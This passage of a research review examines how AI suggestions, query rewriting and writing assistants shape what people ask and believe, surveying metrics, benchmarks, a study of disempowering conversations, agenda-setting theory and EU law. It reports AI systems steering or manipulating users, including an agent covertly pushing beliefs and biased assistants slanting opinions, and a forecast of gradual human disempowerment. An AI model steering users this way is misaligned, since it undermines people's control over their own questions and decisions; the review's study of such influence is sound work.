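acceptance = change in agreement caused by the advice / share of the control group that disagreed

If 60% of the control group agree with the AI's recommendation and 80% of the advised group do, agreement rose by 20 points out of a possible 40, so acceptance is 50%. When people moved away from the advice, the researchers set acceptance to zero. That is reasonable for measuring acceptance, but it would be a mistake in a study of influence, because someone who sees "side effects" and decides to ask about something else has also been influenced. It can also make chance look like an effect. If the advice did nothing, agreement would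 still rise slightly in some cases and fall slightly in others, and replacing the falls with zeros would leave a positive average.

A company can measure the influence of query rewriting in the same way. It can search with the user's original words in a random share of cases and compare the answers with those from rewritten queries, much as Jahani and colleagues did with image prompts.

### What the distance misses

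The 25% is the minimum share of people who changed their question. If 20 people had switched from asking about need to asking about side effects and another 20 had done the reverse, the totals would be unchanged and the distance would be zero, although 40 people had changed their question. All 100 people could have changed their question and still produced the totals in the table. Researchers can find some of these swaps by calculating the distance separately for smaller groups. For example, the list might push new patients towards asking about side effects and long-term patients away from it, which would show up in the groups' separate distances.

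Chance causes the opposite problem, because two groups will differ a little even if the suggestions have no effect. For the three questions in the table, chance alone would produce an average distance of about 8% with 100 people in each group, and about 0.8% with 10,000 in each.

This problem is much worse with real questions, because people word them in thousands of ways. If every wording counted as a different question, two groups that had both seen an empty box could appear to have little in common. A researcher therefore has to sort questions by topic, and her choice of topics affects the distance she measures. Merging topics can lower that distance but never raise it. For example, counting "side effects" and "muscle pain" as one topic hides any movement between them. One safeguard is to choose the topics in advance, split the people without suggestions into two random halves and measure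 the distance between them, which can only come from chance. Smaller groups differ more by chance, so the halves have to be as large as the groups in the main comparison.

A large distance isn't necessarily bad. The 25 people might have learned to ask about a dangerous interaction with another medicine, or they might have stopped asking whether they needed the drug at all. To tell whether the change was good or bad, researchers would also have to look at what people read, understood and decided.

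### Contribution, agency and disempowerment

Other researchers have tried to measure how much of a text comes from a person, or how well an assistant supports people's control over their decisions. *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (2024) takes the first approach, using information theory:

human contribution = I(x, y) / I(y)

Here x is the prompt the person typed and y is the finished text. I(y) measures how surprising the text is, in bits, and I(x, y) measures how much less surprising it becomes once the prompt is known. If a text carries 100 bits of surprise without the prompt and 40 bits with it, the prompt accounts for 60 bits, so the human contribution is 60%.

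This is a sensible way to tell a writer who supplied detailed notes from one who typed "write me an essay". But it takes the person's input as given, regardless of what prompted it. If the woman clicks a suggested question and a chatbot answers it, the question counts as her contribution, as if she had thought of it herself. To correct for that, a researcher would need to know how likely she was to ask it without the suggestion.

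*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests the assistants rather than the text. It scores six behaviours that should support agency, defined as a person's capacity to shape their future by acting on their environment. These behaviours include correcting misinformation and leaving important decisions to the user. GPT-4.1 wrote messages from imaginary users, and the researchers kept 500 varied ones for each behaviour. A second model, o3, scored each assistant's answers out of ten, deducting points for specified faults.

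The behaviour closest to question framing is asking clarifying questions. Each test omits crucial information, and an assistant loses points if it doesn't ask about the most important gap. The 25 models averaged 24.2%, and 12 of the older ones scored under 10%. The newest at the time, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 Opus, scored between 62% and 81%, so the average is a poor guide to current assistants. Scores could also depend on small details of the message. One version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 66.9%, but it asked fewer questions after almost any addition to the message, such as a word limit.

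Another test checks whether the assistant respects what the user cares about. The imaginary users have odd priorities, such as a strong attachment to palindromes, and the assistant should help them act on these instead of steering them towards goals like making more money. Sturgeon and colleagues chose odd values to avoid triggering the models' safety filters, but this makes the test less informative about everyday steering. A model that supports a user's interest in palindromes may still turn a worry about muscle pain into a question about painkiller brands.

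o3's scores agreed more closely with the average rating of human judges (0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement) than individual judges did with the average of the others (0.32). But every test is a single message from an invented user, so it can show that an assistant failed to ask, but not what a person would have done next. Sturgeon and colleagues warn against treating the benchmark as an objective measure or a target, and call for randomised trials of the behaviours it covers.

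Researchers at Anthropic, which makes Claude, led *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of real conversations. They call a person disempowered in a situation if their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not really their own, or their actions go against their values. Claude models rated 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 for the potential to cause each of these. The most common severe rating was for the potential to distort someone's view of reality, found in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and 5% of those about health.

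The researchers measured the potential for harm because a transcript rarely shows what a user values or does next. They also looked for signs of actual harm, such as users who sent a message the assistant had written and then came back to say "it wasn't me". They found actual distortion of beliefs in 0.048% of conversations. Most affected users kept believing what the assistant had confirmed, so asking whether it had misled them would not have exposed the problem. Asking whether they were satisfied would not have exposed it either, because users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm more often than to others.

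These figures are useful for finding extreme cases, but the rating scale would probably miss the influence of a suggested question. A conversation gets the lowest rating for distorting reality if the assistant gives accurate information, corrects misunderstandings and is suitably modest about what it knows. If the woman asks a suggested question about muscle pain and gets an excellent answer, her conversation would count as harmless, whatever she had been about to ask. The check on the ratings was also lenient. Over 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, so "severe" and "moderate" would count as agreeing.

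### Power over the agenda

Political scientists had a similar argument about measurement in the 1960s. In *Who Governs?* (1961), a study of New Haven, Connecticut, Robert Dahl proposed a rough test of influence: counting how often a person successfully started an important policy or vetoed someone else's. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz replied in *Two Faces of Power* (1962) that this covers only one kind of power. People can also use power to keep an issue from coming up, and if they succeed, there is no decision for a researcher to count.

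One of Bachrach and Baratz's examples is a citizens' commission that worked with New Haven's mayor, Richard Lee. The commission neither started nor vetoed any of Lee's proposals, which Dahl took as evidence that it had almost no power. Bachrach and Baratz answer that it might have been so powerful that Lee never proposed anything it would dislike. Dahl himself had noticed that Lee was good at judging what the commission would support.

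An override rate near zero is ambiguous in the same way. Doctors who never overrule an AI system may have stopped thinking about its recommendations. Or the company may have trained the system on the doctors' past overrides, so that it now recommends only what they would have chosen, which would mean they have a great deal of influence over it. The doctors may also agree with every recommendation because suggested questions have already narrowed what they ask.

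This can happen without anyone intending it. Bachrach and Baratz, as quoted in FutureLearn's course material, say that people have power if they "consciously or unconsciously" create barriers to the public airing of conflicts. That would cover a language model whose slant came from its training data, if a model or its maker can hold power in their sense.

However, a list of suggestions is a weak barrier, because the woman can still type any question she likes, whereas a New Haven resident whose complaint never reached the council couldn't put it on the agenda himself. Query rewriting is closer to what Bachrach and Baratz describe, because the system runs the search on its own version of her question without asking her.

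Dahl reasonably insisted that a claim about hidden power needs evidence from concrete decisions, and it is hard to gather evidence about proposals that nobody made. Researchers couldn't rerun the history of New Haven without the commission. A search company can come much closer to that experiment, because it can hide its suggestions from some users and see which questions reappear.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that, on a much larger scale, people could lose control without any single decision to give it up. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people's work and cooperation. A government that needs taxpayers and soldiers has a reason to keep them content. If AI systems replace people in these roles, that reason weakens, even if every system does what its owner asks.

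Parts of their argument can be read as describing power over agendas, though they don't cite Bachrach and Baratz and most of the argument doesn't depend on such power. They say that AI already guides what people create by suggesting phrasings, and they imagine politicians who still make the decisions but increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass and how to write them. Such a politician could reject half of the AI systems' drafts and still never consider a law that no system had proposed.

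This matters for the measures that Kulveit and colleagues suggest, such as the share of major corporate decisions made primarily by AI. If a board chose between three plans that an AI system wrote, the board would presumably count as the decision-maker, so the measure would miss the AI's influence just as the override rate does. Kulveit and colleagues also call for closer monitoring of how deployed systems influence their users. Their argument is a forecast rather than a measurement. Evidence that search suggestions change a quarter of people's questions would support one small step in that argument, but it would not show that people were losing control of their governments.

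### Objections

Newspapers, teachers and leaflets also frame questions, so the woman's question would not have been free of influence even without the suggestions. Withholding the suggestions shows only what they add to everything else that shaped her thinking. A researcher can test a leaflet the same way, by enclosing it with a random half of prescriptions. If the leaflet changed 40% of patients' questions and the suggestions changed 5%, the leaflet would deserve more attention.

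Search suggestions differ from newspapers, which can also influence what people wonder about. The suggestions appear while a user is choosing her words, they offer ways to finish what she has typed, and the company that provides them usually supplies the answer as well.

Autocomplete suggestions can change what people ask, wherever the suggestions come from. In the example, only 30 of 100 people asked about side effects by themselves, but 55 did once they saw the list. Defenders of autocomplete can fairly say that the company is less to blame for this, because most suggestions come from other people's searches and so the public is framing the question. If thousands of patients have asked about side effects, the company didn't invent the worry, and the searcher may be glad to learn of it.

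The list of suggestions isn't an accurate record of what the public asks, either. Matching suggestions to the letters typed can exclude even the most common question, and filters and clicks change the list further.

Finally, researchers built override rates and similar measures for another purpose, and it would be unfair to call them failures for not doing something else. The formulas collected in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) make that purpose clear. Over-reliance, for example, is

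over-reliance = correct first decisions changed to incorrect ones because of the AI's advice / decisions where the person and the AI first disagreed

This works well when a radiologist and a program disagree about a scan and a biopsy later shows who was right. It can't apply to a question, because there is no correct question for the list to lead the woman away from.

The objection is a valid defence of the measures, but a healthy override rate still doesn't prove that people remain in charge. A hospital could test that claim by hiding suggested questions from a random half of its doctors, then comparing override rates and final treatments between the two halves. If the override rates matched but the treatments differed by more than chance would explain, the suggestions would have influenced treatment in a way that override rates don't measure.

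## Can warnings or better design protect people's own questions?

If a hospital found that suggested questions changed how its doctors treated patients, it could remove the suggestions, but it would lose the useful ones too. Researchers have tried to reduce the unwanted influence of such tools without removing them, mostly by warning people or helping them search and write more carefully. Few of their trials measured whether people ended up asking the questions they would have asked without the tools.

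### Alerts on search results

The largest test of warnings took place in the days before the British general election of May 2015. For *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017) gave 3,600 people, most of them Americans, up to 15 minutes to read about David Cameron and Ed Miliband. Everyone had the same 30 web pages, but one group saw those favouring Cameron first, another saw those favouring Miliband first, and a third saw the two kinds alternate. The researchers also randomly assigned people to see no alert, a banner naming the candidate the ranking favoured, or the banner plus a mark beside each result.

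| Alert | Increase in votes for the favoured candidate | Share of the effect removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0% | – |
| Banner | 22.1% | 43% |
| Banner and a mark on each result | 13.8% | 65% |

(The middle column uses the same measure as Epstein's other voting experiments.)

Epstein and colleagues say that only alternating the search results between candidates eliminated the effect. An alternating list gives neither candidate an advantage, so this result is not very surprising. Alternation also requires two clear sides with enough pages on each, so it suits searches about an election better than searches about a prescription.

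The alerts did more than make people notice the slant. Without an alert, 8.1% of people complained about the bias on their own, and their votes shifted more than other people's (67.9% against 36.8%). With the banner, those who complained shifted slightly less than the rest. People who complain may differ from the rest in other ways, but noticing a slant doesn't guarantee protection from it.

The detailed alert also led some people away from the favoured candidate. They may have found better evidence further down the list, or voted against the ranking because they disliked being steered. In the second case, the alert would have replaced one influence with another.

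Someone also has to judge the slant before an alert can report it. In this experiment, four people had rated every page in advance. Epstein and colleagues propose a browser extension that would do this automatically, but they acknowledge that bias would need a new definition for each subject. They also fixed the search query, so the experiment tested how people read results, not what they asked. To give the woman with the prescription an equivalent alert, a program would have to detect that the list left out the question of whether she needs the drug, and tell her so.

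### Why warnings failed in co-writing

Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned people who were writing with a biased assistant, but the warnings made no measurable difference. One possible reason is that the writers had only one-sided suggestions, so they had to think of the other side's arguments themselves. The searchers could find the other side in their list of results. In the detailed version, they could see that the list switched sides at the sixteenth result, and many more of them clicked there.

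The alerts were also more specific, and people saw them while reading, whereas the writers heard about the bias before or after the task. According to Epstein and colleagues, an earlier study of vaccination searches found that general warnings had little effect unless they came with clear factual information.

A recent experiment suggests that well-timed warnings can also reduce a language model's influence. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), people talked to an AI agent that was trying to change their beliefs on one of eight topics. Without help, their beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the agent's goal on a 100-point scale, compared with 3.3 points among people who saw notices about its manipulative tactics during the conversation. Those notices had tactics to expose, but when an assistant finishes a sentence with a true statement about addiction, there may be nothing to warn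 about except that it could have mentioned old friends instead.

Influence may also be harder to discount when people are writing than when they are reading. A reader can dismiss a slanted page as someone else's opinion, but the people in *Reactive Writers* developed the assistant's topics in their own words.

The contrast with the alerts may also be smaller than it looks, because the co-writing experiment could have failed to detect a warning effect as small as the simple banner's.

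These explanations are untested because the three studies used different warnings, tasks and topics. Researchers could test the first two by marking each writing suggestion with the side it favours and also giving half the writers an opposing suggestion.

### Help with searching

Another approach is to teach people to search better while they search. *Seek and You Shall Find* (Bink, Risius and colleagues, 2026) tested a sidebar that gave search tips to people looking into medical questions, such as whether probiotics help treat eczema. It first offered searches to clarify unfamiliar terms. After the first query, it suggested wording such as "systematic review". People who opened nothing for 20 seconds got a tip about reading whole pages, and those who came back from a page got one about comparing sources.

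The study recruited 170 people and randomly assigned them to search with or without the sidebar.

| | Ordinary results | With the sidebar |
|---|---|---|
| Queries per person | 1.12 | 1.96 |
| Results viewed per person | 1.30 | 2.64 |
| Correct answers | 73.2% | 73.0% |

People worked harder but were no more accurate. The sidebar seemed to help on harder questions and hurt slightly on easy ones, but only about 12 people with the sidebar answered each question, so one person could change a question's score by eight points.

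Some of the extra searches came from the sidebar's own suggestions. The 74 people who had the sidebar made about 62 more searches than they would have at the control group's rate. Seventeen people clicked suggestions in the query tip, making 25 to 35 searches this way, so the tip could directly account for 40% to 56% of the increase. Several others clicked nothing but used wording similar to the suggestions in their next query. Bink and colleagues reasonably count this as a sign of learning, but it is also influence that click counts don't measure.

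An older experiment changed the suggestions themselves. Yamamoto and Yamamoto (2019) describe it in *批判的なウェブ検索を促進するクエリプライミング* ("Query priming that promotes critical web search"), having first presented the work in 2018. They asked 118 people in Japan to research questions such as whether cinnamon works against diabetes. Half saw eight ordinary suggestions. For the other half, they replaced four of the eight with words such as "evidence", "comparison" and "statistics".

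The new words led university graduates to look at results pages more often (6.13 times per task, up from 4.72), and other people somewhat more often (4.90, up from 4.14). Only graduates made more searches. The researchers suspect that graduates had already learned to think critically and the words reminded them to do so. If so, the words are less useful to people who haven't learned to think critically, who may need the most help.

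Yamamoto and Yamamoto based their idea on priming, in which a word changes later behaviour without the person realising it. Their example is a 1996 experiment in which words about old age made people walk more slowly, a result that other researchers have since failed to reproduce. Some of their findings can be explained more simply by the fact that adding "evidence" to a query brings up different pages. People cited pages with authoritative references more often only while the new suggestions were available. But they kept searching more in two final tasks that had no suggestions, so some of the habit lasted at least a few minutes. Yamamoto and Yamamoto left open whether people's answers became more accurate.

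Results elsewhere are mixed too. Elsweiler, who also worked on the sidebar, says people still remembered the lessons from one set of search tips a week later, but attempts to make searchers more intellectually humble had weaker effects.

### Slowing writers down

In *Think Before You Accept* (2026), students had to explain in writing why they were adopting an AI's revisions to an academic text. The randomised experiment found that this made them better at telling sound suggestions from flawed ones. But some students wrote superficial explanations, and others didn't know enough about the subject to judge.

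This remedy works best when a suggestion can be wrong. The woman writing to her doctor could easily justify a suggested sentence about muscle pain, because muscle pain is sensible to mention. Justifying it wouldn't lead her to ask what she had been about to write instead, and she would already have read the suggestion.

Writing a first draft alone might protect a writer better. The closest evidence comes from Röttger and colleagues. In their study, the model distorted readers' impressions of a writer about half as much when it started from the writer's own paragraph. That result is about readers' impressions, so it can't show whether drafting first protects the writer's opinion.

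Several studies of writing tools measure whether a text feels like the writer's own, but that feeling is a poor guide to the tool's influence. In *Who Owns the Text?* (2026), 176 people wrote an email without AI, then a proposal and a cover letter with AI suggestions they could request one sentence at a time. Their sense of ownership was about 0.85 to 1.0 points lower on a seven-point scale with AI, though people may simply feel more attached to an email than to a business proposal. When the suggestions imitated the person's own style, their sense of ownership recovered by 0.43 points, even though the share of AI text rose by five percentage points.

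*Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) concerns tools that get people to write more before the AI does. These tools may do more than increase the feeling of ownership, because a longer prompt leaves the model less to fill in. But the prompt still has to come from the person, and chatbots now suggest prompts too.

### Settings and filters

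Users tend to ask for control. The writers interviewed for *Co-Writing with AI, on Human Terms* (2025) insisted on being able to accept, reject or change suggestions, and they valued being able to turn the AI off for all or part of a text. One said that pop-up suggestions "would not change my sense of ownership over the text". But being able to reject suggestions did not fully protect the people in Jakesch and colleagues' experiment. Turning suggestions off should work better, since the user then never sees the suggested idea.

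Jhaver interviewed 20 search engine users about autocomplete and reported in Information Matters that they wanted similar tools. They wanted to block or mute suggestions, filter out chosen words and see the sources behind each suggestion. A word filter would let the woman remove "side effects", but it couldn't show her the question about whether she needs the drug. Seeing sources might help more. If she knew that "side effects" appeared because many people had searched for it, she would be less likely to take it as advice about what matters. The interviews didn't test whether any of these tools would change what people ask.

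Where suggestions are on by default, as they were in Gmail and Codex, an off switch also works only if people suspect they need it. Most people in the co-writing experiments saw nothing unreasonable in the biased suggestions, so few would have looked for the setting.

A better default might be to show suggestions only on request, as the editor in *Who Owns the Text?* does. The woman could then type her question in her own words and ask for suggestions afterwards. She would have to type more, and this wouldn't undo the influence of fifteen years of earlier suggestions, but she would write her first question before seeing the current list.

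### What European law covers

Tsirtsis and colleagues argue that neither of the European Union's two main laws in this area is likely to stop a model from slanting people's posts. Their legal analysis covers models that edit and explain posts, so it applies to search suggestions and query rewriting only by analogy.

The AI Act classifies systems intended to influence elections or voting as high risk, but a tool for improving posts has a different purpose, even if it affects how people vote. The Act also requires a label on AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. That rule doesn't cover private letters or search queries. Makers of the largest models must assess "systemic risks", but the researchers doubt that biased editing would qualify.

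They don't discuss the Act's ban on manipulative techniques in Article 5, which looks more relevant at first. The ban covers AI systems whose subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques materially distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The techniques must also lead people to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

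Ordinary autocomplete would probably escape this ban, because users can see the suggestions and offering popular searches is hardly deceptive. An assistant with a secret instruction to argue for one side comes closer to breaking it. Query rewriting is often invisible to the user, but a company could say it was trying to find what she wanted. In each case, a regulator would also have to show significant harm. The condition about a different decision depends on what people would have decided without the tool, so an experiment that withholds the tool at random could provide evidence, at least for a group.

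Another option is the Digital Services Act, which makes search engines and platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU assess risks to elections, public debate, public health and freedom of information, among other things. A large search engine could therefore have to examine its suggestions if they posed such a risk. Tsirtsis and colleagues think biased editing might harm public debate or voting, but say that researchers have not yet shown that it does and that judges might not accept it as a systemic risk. They also doubt that the EU would enforce the law against large American companies.

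The Oxford Internet Institute says in its announcement that existing rules do not yet cover this form of influence. The paper's legal section is more careful and leaves open that both laws could apply if someone proved the effects, so the gap is partly a lack of evidence.

### Broader suggestions also shape questions

Suggestions that encourage broader searches still influence what people ask. In a field experiment reported in *Priming in Search*, the Chinese delivery company Meituan showed some users a list of popular types of food. These users made more broad searches and fewer specific ones, looked at more products and bought more. Some may have found a dinner they liked better, but the higher sales don't show that broader searches were good for users, because Meituan profits from the extra purchases either way.

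Leung and Urminsky found that broader answers also changed people's beliefs, but they didn't check whether those beliefs became more accurate. *Searching for the Whole Truth* (2023) warns that attempts to counter confirmation bias in search, such as suggesting alternative queries, have unwanted side effects. Designers can't avoid the problem by aiming for a neutral list, because every list has a first item and leaves something out.

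One way to justify a suggestion is to show that the user would accept it if she knew why it was there. Elsweiler distinguishes nudging, which steers people without explanation, from boosting, which teaches them a skill they can use elsewhere. The sidebar explained its tips, so by that standard it is easier to defend than the Japanese query priming, which worked implicitly. But explanations take attention that someone worried about a new prescription may not have.

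Asking users for approval afterwards is less reliable than asking in advance. After writing with a biased assistant, people remembered their earlier opinions as closer to the assistant's position than they probably were. A person whose question has changed may similarly misremember what they first wanted to ask, and so approve of the change. Before the woman searches, her doctor could ask whether she wants to see questions about the drug's benefits as well as its harms.

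It also matters whether a tool adds to a patient's question or replaces it. A search engine could suggest "how much does it lower my risk" beside "side effects" and still search for exactly what she typed, so she would be free to ignore the suggestions. Its makers would still need to show that patients who saw the suggestions understood their choice better than patients who didn't.
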